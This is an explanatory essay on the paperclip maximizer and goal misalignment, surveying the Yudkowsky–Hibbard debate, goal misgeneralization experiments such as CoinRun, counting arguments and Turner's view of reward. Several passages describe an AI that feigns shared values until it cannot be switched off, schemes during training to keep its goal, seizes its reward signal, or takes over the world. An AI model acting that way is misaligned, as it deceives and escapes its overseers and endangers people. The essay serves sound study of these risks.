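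In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reached a similar conclusion by asking how much information a safe objective would need. They consider objectives that score outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered, rather than actions, such as whether the doctor acted as a good doctor would. Under the conditions they assume, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind causes a catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. This holds whether the designers write the objective in code or fit it to human ratings.

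An incompetent agent is quite safe in this model. An untrained robot that moves its joints at random will fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen objective would rearrange the world to suit it, and very few arrangements of the world are good for us. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount gives valuable results, just as the recommender did best midway. They note that most known cases of systems exploiting flaws in their objectives have been benign and that designers could usually fix the objective. They regard this as compatible with their result, since the conditions for catastrophe include a level of competence those systems lacked. But it also means we can't learn from the harmless cases whether the conditions hold in the real world.

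### How this became the popular version

When *Superintelligence* came out, the press immediately began citing the paperclip example. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reported that Bostrom had devised it to expose our habit of imagining superintelligent machines as clever humans. That is close to the point of Bostrom's 2003 paper. Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, an article about the book, instead described an AI that gets its paperclip goal from "fallible human designers".

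The story soon spread in versions without paperclips. *The AI Revolution* (Urban, January 2015), a long illustrated essay on the blog Wait But Why, told of a robotic arm called Turry. A small company builds Turry to write friendly notes to customers and tells it to write and test as many as it can. Turry becomes superintelligent, kills everyone, and starts turning the earth into paper, pens and copies of itself. The company gives its order explicitly and for an ordinary commercial reason.

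In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the AI. It begins with a button that makes one paperclip per click, and it ends when the player has used up all the matter in the universe. Players probably learn instrumental convergence better from the game than from any essay, because they go after money, computing power and human trust without being told to. The game doesn't show how an AI might get the goal of making paperclips, because the player starts with it.

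This version is still current. In September 2026, IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026) retold the story, and its headline makes the goal part of the AI's design. The same month, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, opened with paperclip factories alongside nuclear war and engineered disease. On 5 December, Live Science published *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), an excerpt from the computer scientist Toby Walsh's book *God AI*. The excerpt's introduction attributes the danger to a "poorly thought out prompt".

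Calling the goal a "prompt" attributes the mistake to the user, who types the prompt into a finished system. In Bostrom's version, the designers make the mistake by building the wrong goal into the machine. A bad prompt leads to a paperclip maximizer only if the system adopts the user's words as its final goal and ignores what the user obviously wanted.

### Would a superintelligence know what we meant?

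The obvious objection, which is as old as the story, is that an AI clever enough to take over the world would surely realize that nobody who asks for smiles wants paralysed faces.

Bostrom accepted that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but wrote that its goal would be what the programmers' code specified, not what they had in mind. Knowing their intentions would still be useful to the AI, because it could then pretend to share them until nobody could switch it off.

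Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thought this reply made no sense. He had attacked the idea in a 2012 essay, *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence*, and developed the criticism in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He criticized a scenario in which an AI tries to make people happy by forcing everyone onto a supply of dopamine, a chemical involved in pleasure and motivation. He argued that we would take this suggestion as a sign of insanity if it came from a person, so it is odd to call the same behavior consistent with superintelligence in a machine.

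The AI in the story has read everything people have written about happiness, and it hears them begging it to stop. It also knows that fallible engineers wrote its goal. All of this is evidence that its plan isn't what the engineers intended. Loosemore argued that an AI that took such evidence seriously would drop the plan, while one that was unable to would make similar blunders in everything else it did and could hardly outwit the human race.

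Rob Bensinger replied to Loosemore's earlier essay in a 2013 LessWrong post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole usually knows what the legislature intended. She uses the loophole anyway because she works for her client, and we don't conclude that she has misunderstood the law. In the same way, the AI can be right about what we meant and also right that the dopamine plan scores highest by the goal its engineers mistakenly gave it.

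Bensinger also argued that programmers have to write the goal into an early version of the AI, which is still too limited to understand human intentions. By the time it has improved itself enough to understand them, it has a reason to protect the goal it already has. Programmers would face the same problem if they gave it the goal of doing what we mean, because they would have to express "what we mean" in code before any machine understood the phrase.

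This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone would make the AI safe. Loosemore's objection to the machine's design is stronger. As Danaher noted, critics like Loosemore say that the story assumes one style of AI development, which engineers need not follow. Bensinger's reply assumes that the goal is separate from the AI's knowledge of the world, that programmers write it down early, and that nothing the AI learns afterwards changes it. If engineers could build a machine that understood people first and give it a goal afterwards, they could try to state the goal in terms of what it already understood. Developers train language models in roughly this order. Building the machine this way would defeat Bensinger's argument from timing but not his distinction between knowing and caring, because the machine would still have to adopt the goal as well as understand it.

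A commenter on Grace's notes asked about an AI told to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise stopping the world from going on as usual. If it can't understand the second half of that request, why should we expect it to understand "make ten paperclips"? One possible answer is that a programmer might be able to define a paperclip but never the world going on as usual, but paperclips aren't so easy to define in code either. A crude definition might include photographs of paperclips, or bits of bent wire too small to hold anything. To make an AI reliably pursue real paperclips, engineers would need a way to get an ordinary human concept into its goal, and they could then try the same method on concepts that matter more.

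## From goals written by programmers to goals learned from examples

One way to put a human concept into an AI's goal is to have the AI learn the concept from examples. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed doing this with human happiness. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, and the two argued about it for years. The argument about learned goals began about a decade before deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, became the dominant approach in AI research after 2012.

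### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard began with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids robots to harm people. He thought such laws would always be ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to give machines an emotion, love for all humans. Engineers would train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire this learned recognition into a much more intelligent machine as its source of reward. That machine would learn to do whatever made people happy, and to predict their happiness so that it could plan ahead.

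Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine that maximized average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, because that would raise the average. He suggested a mother's love as a better model, since a mother values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it.

Hibbard did not assume that intelligence would make a machine kind. In May 2003, he wrote on the SL4 mailing list that "values and intelligence are independent", which is close to the orthogonality thesis. He started with faces because engineers could teach a machine to recognize a smile much sooner than it could understand a goal like universal altruism. A machine can't use such a goal until it understands the words, and it can't learn to understand them without some values to guide its learning. Bensinger raised the same problem of timing ten years later.

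### Mannequins

In December 2002, three months before his paperclip message, Yudkowsky asked Hibbard what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted. He also argued that a simple reward-driven machine would delete its own reward system as soon as it could rewrite itself, because a component that might change its goals could only interfere with achieving its current ones. The machine would then keep whatever goals it had at that moment, including any mistakes.

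The smiling-faces example was originally about mannequins. Yudkowsky had challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one specific rule that would help. On 29 May 2003, Hibbard suggested a rule for learning machines above a threshold speed, which he guessed was 10¹⁵ operations per second. Human happiness would have to be their only initial source of reward, and experts on human behavior would train the software that recognized it. Yudkowsky replied the same day that a drug could satisfy this rule, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would appear to work until it was strong enough to replace people with mannequins.

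This answer is also evidence about what Yudkowsky meant by the paperclips, though it isn't conclusive because he doesn't mention them in it. It shows that 11 weeks after his paperclip message, he was worried about an AI that people train for something sensible but that ends up making tiny, worthless objects. Earlier in May, he had written that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the problem is people doing it by accident. Both messages make his later account of the paperclips more believable.

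Hibbard replied the next day that an intelligent mind would build a model of what makes people happy, including family life, food, shelter, freedom and friends. He wrote that a baby first loves its mother for simple things like warmth and milk, but develops a much richer attachment as it learns. He was moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

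The example shows that simple rewards can grow into something better in a human being, but not that they would in a machine. Hibbard wouldn't want the tape recording, because he cares about his wife and not only the sound. A machine that cared only about the sound could know everything about marriage and still choose the recording.

### Smiley faces and tanks

In 2004 Hibbard revised his design so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is, instead of having engineers set its ability to recognize happiness in advance. The machine would be rewarded when people agreed with its judgments of happiness, while a separate process learned how to make people happy.

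Two years later Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book that Bostrom was editing. He quoted the 2001 proposal and asked whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He called this a technical failure. In the passage quoted in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he defined that as code that runs exactly as written but doesn't do what its programmers think it does. Happiness might be a good goal, but the machine would have learned a different one.

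To show how this could happen, Yudkowsky told a story about the US Army, though he had never found its source and wasn't sure it was true. Researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It then classified all the remaining photographs correctly. But when the Pentagon tried it on other photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Their test didn't reveal this because the test photographs had the same difference in weather.

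Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself because the AI in his chapter was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Hibbard thought that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build software that recognized faces better than people do.

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart. Any computer can detect that two pictures are different by comparing their pixels. But it also has to decide whether they belong in the same category, and nothing in a picture determines that. If the researchers had wanted to sort sunny days from cloudy ones, they could have used the same photographs and labels, and a network that learned to spot tanks would have seemed to be the one that made the mistake. The table, adapted from his example, compares two concepts that an AI might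 learn from the same labels.

| Picture | Label in training | If the AI learns "smiling person" | If the AI learns "smile shape" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frowning person | No | No | No |
| Cat | No | No | No |
| Tiny molecular smiley face | Not shown | No | Yes |

Both concepts fit all the training labels, and so do many others. Suppose each picture has only four pixels, each black or white, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible pictures. A concept sorts every picture into yes or no, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts. Labeling ten pictures leaves six unlabeled, so 2⁶ = 64 concepts still fit every label. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky used pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ of those, so even a billion labels would leave almost all of them unlabeled.

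The labels alone therefore can't determine which concept the AI learns. The concept also depends on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules to others that fit the data equally well. Yudkowsky thought that more computing power wouldn't help, and that a network the size of a planet would have learned to recognize the weather from the same photographs.

Hibbard replied that people must agree about most categories, because otherwise they couldn't understand one another. He argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people about categories would learn the ones they use, and almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. Yudkowsky had already objected to this version too, on the grounds that an AI rewarded by people's agreement might fill space with tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!"

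Yudkowsky also doubted that people could correct the mistake in time. In his scenario, the AI can't make molecular smiley faces early on, so nobody has reason to tell it that they don't count. By the time it can, it is a superintelligence, and the reward from vast numbers of smiley faces outweighs any number of human frowns.

*Magical Categories* has a better example of a case missing from the training data. In it, an AI learns to tell living people from dead people using pictures from ancient Greece. The AI then has to decide whether it would be murder to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the labels on those pictures don't answer the question. This problem is harder than the smiley faces because people disagree about such cases, so there is no consensus for the AI to learn.

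### Learning a concept and having it as a goal

The dispute combined the questions of whether a machine can learn what human happiness is and whether human happiness would then be its goal.

Hibbard's 2001 design paired a recognizer, which engineers trained early and then left unchanged, with a far more intelligent machine that the recognizer rewarded. The machine could tell a smiley face from a person and still be rewarded for making smiley faces, so Yudkowsky didn't contradict himself. Hibbard's 2004 revision was a sensible response, because a recognizer that keeps learning has some chance of keeping up with the machine it rewards. But the objection about the speakers still applied, since the recognizer now depended on signs of agreement, which a powerful machine could fake.

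A perfect smile recognizer wouldn't be enough either. At the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposed that Hibbard had taught an AI exactly which human expressions count as smiles. The AI would please its programmers only until it was strong enough to fix their faces in a smile and mass-produce copies, much as in Bostrom's smile example. The AI learned the concept it was taught, but its programmers mistakenly taught it smiles when people wanted happiness. This fits the misstated-goal reading, even though nobody wrote the goal down.

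Hibbard later found a mistake in his proposal, but a different one from the mistake Yudkowsky had accused him of. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he acknowledged that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. It could do this while understanding perfectly what life satisfaction is. He wrote that a paper he published in 2012 had superseded the proposal.

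Both men assumed that the machine would pursue whatever its recognizer rewarded. The learned-goal reading drops that assumption too, because a machine trained with a perfect recognizer might still learn a different goal that earned the same rewards in training.

### What deep learning changed

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace used faces to make nearly the opposite point from Yudkowsky's. She noted that neural networks had become very good at learning what human faces look like. Almost none of the faces on a website of computer-generated portraits were obviously misshapen.

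Grace was answering Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile. He had suggested that if programmers left boredom out of an AI's values, it might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated forever. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but networks trained on faces don't leave out noses. A child drawing a face from memory might, and someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom in the same way. An AI that learned values from a lot of data would be more likely to get many of them slightly wrong than to miss one altogether.

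Grace thought the danger then depends on how far an AI's values would be from ours and how far they could be without causing a disaster. People's values differ too, so if an AI's values fell within the human range, letting it shape the future might be no worse than letting other people shape it. She made an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the values its trainers want, because its real values could be almost anything.

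One reply is that the networks on that website produce typical faces, whereas a maximizer would look for the most facelike thing possible. Suppose a face detector gives real faces at most 99 points, but mistakenly gives 100 points to one meaningless pattern in a billion. Anyone who tests it on ordinary photographs will probably never notice the mistake. A program that searches all possible images for the highest score will find one of the meaningless patterns every time. Researchers who run such searches on real networks often get strange textures that nobody would call a face.

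This reply is strong if the AI searches very hard for whatever scores highest, as a paperclip maximizer would, but much weaker if the AI does roughly what a decent person would do in its place. That is more like producing a typical face than the highest-scoring one. Grace is also partly right, because the detector hasn't left out noses. It works well on ordinary images and fails on odd ones that people find only by searching for them.

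Readers have also gone back to *Magical Categories*, in which Yudkowsky mocked the idea of building a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Sixteen years later, commenters pointed out that programmers had since trained networks to play chess from records of games, and that Stockfish, a leading chess program, now uses a neural network to judge positions. His defenders answered that the Go program AlphaGo also relied heavily on search, and that its successors learned by playing against themselves, not from a fixed set of games. Even so, the example is now much less convincing. Astronomically many concepts still fit the data, but in many areas the inductive bias of neural networks has turned out to favor concepts close to the ones people wanted.

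One commenter asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces, and it classified them the way people would. Another objected that Yudkowsky would have predicted this. Training rewards the model for answers that people rate highly, so it would give the answer people like regardless of its goal. To do so reliably, though, it must have learned what people mean by a smile. The test therefore supports Hibbard's view that a machine can learn the concept, but it is little evidence about whether the concept would be the machine's goal.

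Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say he never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, only that it would care about them. His critics quote *Magical Categories*, where he wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication" and that no training data available in an AI's childhood could fully convey a category like "good". These claims are compatible, because he expected a superintelligence to understand our values eventually but doubted that labeled examples could convey them to a young AI while people could still change its goals. That doubt now looks too strong, since today's language models understand many subtle human concepts while their developers can still retrain them. The developers still need to make the models act on those concepts.

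### A different question

Earlier researchers asked what goal to give an AI. Yudkowsky's best-known answer, coherent extrapolated volition, was that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) places this work in the second of three periods in the history of AI safety. Before about 2000, writers mostly speculated. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others treated AI systems as agents that maximize expected value and asked what such agents would do. After 2014, deep learning gave researchers a much better idea of what advanced AI might look like, and more of them began to run experiments.

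Researchers increasingly asked what training produces. In a 2016 essay called *Prosaic AI Alignment*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, argued that researchers should work on aligning powerful systems built with existing methods, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning. Developers might build such systems without ever learning how intelligence works, so he thought researchers shouldn't wait for that discovery. Christiano still worried that a capable AI would pursue the wrong thing, but he didn't assume that its designers would understand its workings well enough to choose its goal directly.

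Three years later, *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) listed the maximizer argument as the main one Yudkowsky and Bostrom had used to found the field, and noted that others had since challenged parts of it. Some researchers doubted that expected utility was the right way to think about AI, while Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson doubted that AI would improve in one sudden leap. The essay separately listed the "target loading problem", which remains even if we know exactly what we want a superintelligence to do. Coherent extrapolated volition can't solve that problem, because it only describes what the goal should be.

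Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, described another change in the case for worrying about AI. He found that the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depended on a sudden jump in one system's abilities. Without the jump, it is harder to see how a single AI could get far enough ahead to take over, or why people couldn't solve the problem by trial and error. An AI that hides its real goals until it is powerful also becomes less likely, because weaker systems would probably try to do the same and get caught.

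Adamczewski writes that Christiano and Grace stopped assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities but kept the alignment problem. They argued that if AI systems with the wrong goals spread through the economy, human values could gradually lose their influence over the future. Others worried about misuse, war or ruthless competition, none of which requires an AI with the wrong goal.

Adamczewski was writing only about speed, but speed is connected to how an AI gets its goals. Programmers who write the goal for an AI that improves overnight have to get it right the first time. If the goal comes from training and the AI improves over several years, they can look at what each round of training has produced and try again. One response to Adamczewski was that this may not be enough, because an obvious flaw can still be hard to fix, and companies may keep using a flawed system that is useful.

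Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann adapted the older argument to trained systems in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They argued that a large network trained to predict data, and then trained further with human feedback, could learn to exploit its raters' mistakes, pick up goals that lead it astray in new situations, and seek power to achieve them. They kept instrumental convergence and the worry about deception, but dropped the hand-written utility function and the requirement that the AI be a perfect maximizer. The AI does still need goals that are stable and far-reaching enough to make power worth having, and researchers can test whether it has them. Later versions of the paper added more experimental evidence.

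All these arguments depend heavily on what a system does in situations unlike its training. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a more recent essay, treats this as an unsolved problem even for an AI that isn't pretending to be good. The AI's motives have to carry over safely to new situations, including the first one where a failure would be catastrophic. The essay adds that this gets harder the less human the motives are, because people find it harder to predict what alien motives will lead to. The molecular smiley face is a small example of this difficulty, since an AI could classify every photograph of a person correctly and still misclassify the smiley face.

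## Second reading: training produces a goal nobody chose

In the learned-goal reading, people train an AI to do something sensible, and it ends up pursuing a different goal. They don't misstate what they want, and the training score may even measure it exactly. Yudkowsky now says he meant this lesson from the start.

Getting from there to a universe full of squiggles requires three premises. The first is that training rewards behavior, and many different goals would produce the same rewarded behavior. The second is that a goal only slightly off target becomes worthless to us once a powerful AI pursues it to the extreme. The third is that the most efficient way to satisfy an accidental goal may be to repeat a tiny pattern until the matter runs out. The evidence is much stronger for some of these premises than for others, and one can accept some without the rest.

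MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a statement of the institute's position, concludes that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that human extinction is the expected result of building one with anything like today's methods. MIRI also holds that solving long-horizon problems is essentially the same as pursuing goals, which would mean that developers can't have the ability without the goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at greater length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", relies mainly on a comparison with evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many strange drives rather than one neat goal, so they aren't predicting a paperclip maximizer in the strict sense.

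### Many goals fit the same behavior

Hubinger and colleagues explained in 2019 how a goal could slip through training. Their name for a trained network that runs its own search over plans is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", because it sits one level below the learning algorithm that produced it. If the network always finds the best plan for its own objective, then training amounts to this:

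θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

θ stands for the network's weights and π_θ for the behavior those weights produce. O_base is the score the developers chose, and O_mesa is the network's own objective. "Argmax" means "whichever option makes this highest", and E means "on average". The left-hand part describes the learning algorithm, which picks the weights whose behavior scores best. O_mesa doesn't appear in that part and affects the choice of weights only through the behavior it leads to, so training can't separate two objectives that lead to the same behavior.

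Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the training score depends only on the lamp. A network whose goal is to light the lamp and a network whose goal is to press the button will both press it as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light rather than the press, which is a clue to what is being scored, but it doesn't favor either network because they behave identically.

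Hubinger and colleagues also give the example of a cleaning robot that has learned the goal of sweeping dusty floors as many times as possible. Pursuing this goal in training gets the floors clean. If the robot can later scatter the dust again after sweeping, it will, so that it has another dusty floor to sweep.

### The coin at the end of the level

These robots and lamps were imaginary, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced a real case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a video game called CoinRun. The player's character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin, which earns 10 points. Nothing else earns any. The researchers trained a neural network on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they tested it on levels with the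 coin in random places. The network still dodged the enemies and ran to the far right, but it generally ignored the coin.

The researchers had stated the goal correctly, since the coin was worth 10 points throughout. The network also kept its skill after the change. They called this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which a system loses its competence in a new situation. That loss can cause accidents, but a system that stays competent can work effectively towards the wrong goal.

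A character that runs right will often bump into the coin anyway, so the success rate alone can mislead. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the test, the network got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference might only mean that the trained network was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also found the problem surprisingly easy to reduce. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the network went for the coin far more often in the tests. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere.

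So the experiment supports the premise and also shows a remedy, but the remedy requires developers to know which two things their training has failed to separate. The CoinRun researchers knew because they had deliberately linked the two in training.

Another result makes it harder to say what the network's goal was. One part of the network chose moves, and another, the critic, estimated how many points lay ahead. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. When the researchers let the character pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, though it should have stopped there if its goal was to reach the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall, the part that chose moves had learned to go right, and neither had learned to value the coin.

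In another game, the network had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only the chests earned points. The researchers trained it with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When they reversed the proportions, the network went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only displayed what it already carried. This is perhaps the closest the experiments come to a paperclip maximizer, because the network hoarded keys that had been useful only for opening chests.

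Langosco and colleagues stated that their work doesn't demonstrate a mesa-optimizer and that goal misgeneralization can happen without one. The CoinRun network may have learned only a habit of going right. The difference matters for the paperclip story because a habit of going right won't lead a system to invent new ways of doing so.

### Counting the possible goals

One argument that training will probably produce a wrong goal is that many goals fit the training data and only one of them is right. Hubinger and colleagues reasoned this way when they wrote that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training would have the wrong objective. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar argument, more tentatively, in a report on scheming, in which an AI plays along in training so that it can pursue other goals later. He argued that many goals would give an AI a reason to play along, whereas an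 honest system would need a fairly specific goal to do equally well.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They pointed out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add.

Their example was a real network trained on 992 addition problems, each with two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every problem is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. Requiring the correct answers to the 992 training problems shortens that number by only about 4,000 digits. Nearly all the remaining assignments give nonsense answers to new problems. The network learned to add, although it would almost certainly have failed if training had picked among these assignments at random.

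The bad networks do exist. Belrose and Pope cite researchers who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. These networks scored nearly perfectly in training and did about as well as a coin toss on new data. Ordinary training somehow avoids such networks, even though their weights were usually quite close to those of the good networks it finds.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favor any of them. It works for dice because people make dice to be fair. Elsewhere, the answer depends on how we divide the possibilities. If the only possibilities are "the AI schemes" and "it doesn't", indifference gives a 50% chance of scheming, but finer divisions can give almost any figure.

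Several people replied that Belrose and Pope had refuted a bad count, and that it is better to count the programs that produce patterns of answers than the patterns themselves. Among programs 20 bits long, if a rule needs only 5 bits to specify, the other 15 can be anything, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs follow that rule. A rule that needs 15 bits leaves 5 free, so only 2⁵ = 32 programs follow it. The simpler rule is therefore 1,024 times as common. Addition is a much simpler rule than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers, so this count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add.

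This answers the parody but doesn't restore the original conclusion. The better count gives more weight to simple rules, so someone who expects training to go wrong must argue that the wrong goals are simpler than the right one, or at least that there are enough simple wrong goals to outweigh it. In CoinRun, moving to the right was apparently easier to learn than going to the coin. It is much less obvious that some other goal would be easier to learn for a language model that has already learned what people mean by "helpful".

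CoinRun also limits what the addition example can prove. The CoinRun network generalized very well to levels it had never seen, but it had learned the wrong rule. Networks' ability to generalize is good evidence that they don't end up with random behavior, but we can't infer from it which of two sensible rules they will learn.

The better count leaves open the case that most worries the book's defenders, an AI that knows it is in training and wants to keep its goal. Such an AI would have a reason to give the expected answers whatever its goal was. Its good behavior would then fit almost any goal, and varying the training, as by scattering the coins in CoinRun, wouldn't help. The CoinRun network was far too simple to behave this way. The argument therefore also has to assume that the AI became a capable planner with a goal of its own before training had given it a decent one.

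Belrose and Pope reject that assumption too. They doubt that a trained network has a separate goal that one could replace while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They think talk of goals is a way of describing patterns in behavior. They compare the search for an AI's true goal to an old puzzle about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but it would snap just as readily at any small black dot, so is it aiming at flies or at dots? The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought natural selection couldn't settle this, and took that as a problem for the theory. Belrose and Pope think there is nothing to settle, because a frog that behaves well wherever it is likely to find itself is aiming at the right thing in every sense that matters.

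The disagreement between the two parts of the CoinRun network fits this view fairly well. But a frog in a room full of drifting black beads will snap at them and go hungry, however we describe its goal. A powerful AI could fail in a similar way. It would probably face situations unlike its training, partly because it would create them.

### What reward does

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) the idea that a very capable reinforcement learning agent would want the reward itself. Many people had expected this because textbooks usually describe reinforcement learning as producing agents that maximize reward. They thought the agent would seize whatever mechanism dispenses the reward, as in Bostrom's example of an AI that takes control of its own reward signal.

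Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations in the network that led the robot to do so, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button. It can also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves trash lying around, which is a reason not to press it if the robot cares about putting trash away. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent rather than specifying what it should want.

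Turner answered the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward, like the color of the doors in the maze. He also pointed out that evolution selected for the spread of genes but didn't produce creatures that care mainly about spreading them.

Turner partly agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. He accepts that training a system on a score needn't give it the goal of maximizing that score, and he uses their favorite example. But he disagrees with them about what developers should do. If systems don't learn to maximize their training score, there is less point in looking for a score that would be safe to maximize. He thinks developers should instead ask what each reward will strengthen, and try to grow good motives directly.

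Turner later limited his claim to methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly, without having it plan using a model of the world. He also said he hadn't tried to analyze reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Developers now make the leading systems this way, so the essay can't show what goals those systems have.

More recent work leaves open which motivations training produces. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) considers an AI that wants reward for its own sake, one with a set of habits that different situations trigger, and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Reinforcement learning could favor any of them, because each would behave well in training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, points out that they could act in radically different ways after training. Its author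 also regrets not saying more clearly that the model leaves out reflection, in which an AI might think about its motives and change them.

### Evolution and dog breeding

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which favored ancestors who left more descendants but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page in the book's online supplement, gives squirrels as another example. A squirrel could hoard nuts because it understands winter and wants to pass on its genes, but a simple urge to hoard nuts was far easier for evolution to produce. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, works similarly because it strengthens whatever happens to perform well.

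Hubinger and colleagues had given a reason why such urges might be more than an accident. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Feeling pain takes much less computation. Similarly, a network with limited capacity might do better with useful things as its direct goals than by working out each time how they serve the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues also said a system might start with such substitutes and become better aligned as training went on. They called evolution only an "evocative analogy" and didn't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

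Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for training than natural selection. Nobody directs natural selection, whereas developers choose what to train on and can change it when they dislike the results. If people had bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, he would expect the breeding to work across the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the program carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

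*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses dogs as its test case. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they release a lot of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see a human face. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and those that do were mostly bred for aggression. The paper still opposes handing the world to a superintelligent dog, because it might replace us with owners who never go to work and never tire of throwing the ball.

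One of the book's defenders answered with the example of tigers, which can hunt by stealth despite being bright orange because deer can't easily tell orange from green. Selection therefore never acted against the color. Breeding likewise works only on the traits that somebody checks, and others can change a lot without anyone noticing. Breeders who wanted pugs with flat faces also got pugs that struggle to breathe. Developers check what a model does in tests, but they may be unable to detect some of its traits.

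That seems right, and it shows that breeding can have surprises. But breeders can see the pug's trouble breathing and could correct it if they cared enough. A trait that appears only when it is too late to correct is a harder problem. A breeder can watch how a dog treats children, but can't find out how it would behave in command of an army. Developers face a similar problem with an AI that could one day overpower them, because any test that gave it a real chance to do so would put them in the danger they were testing for.

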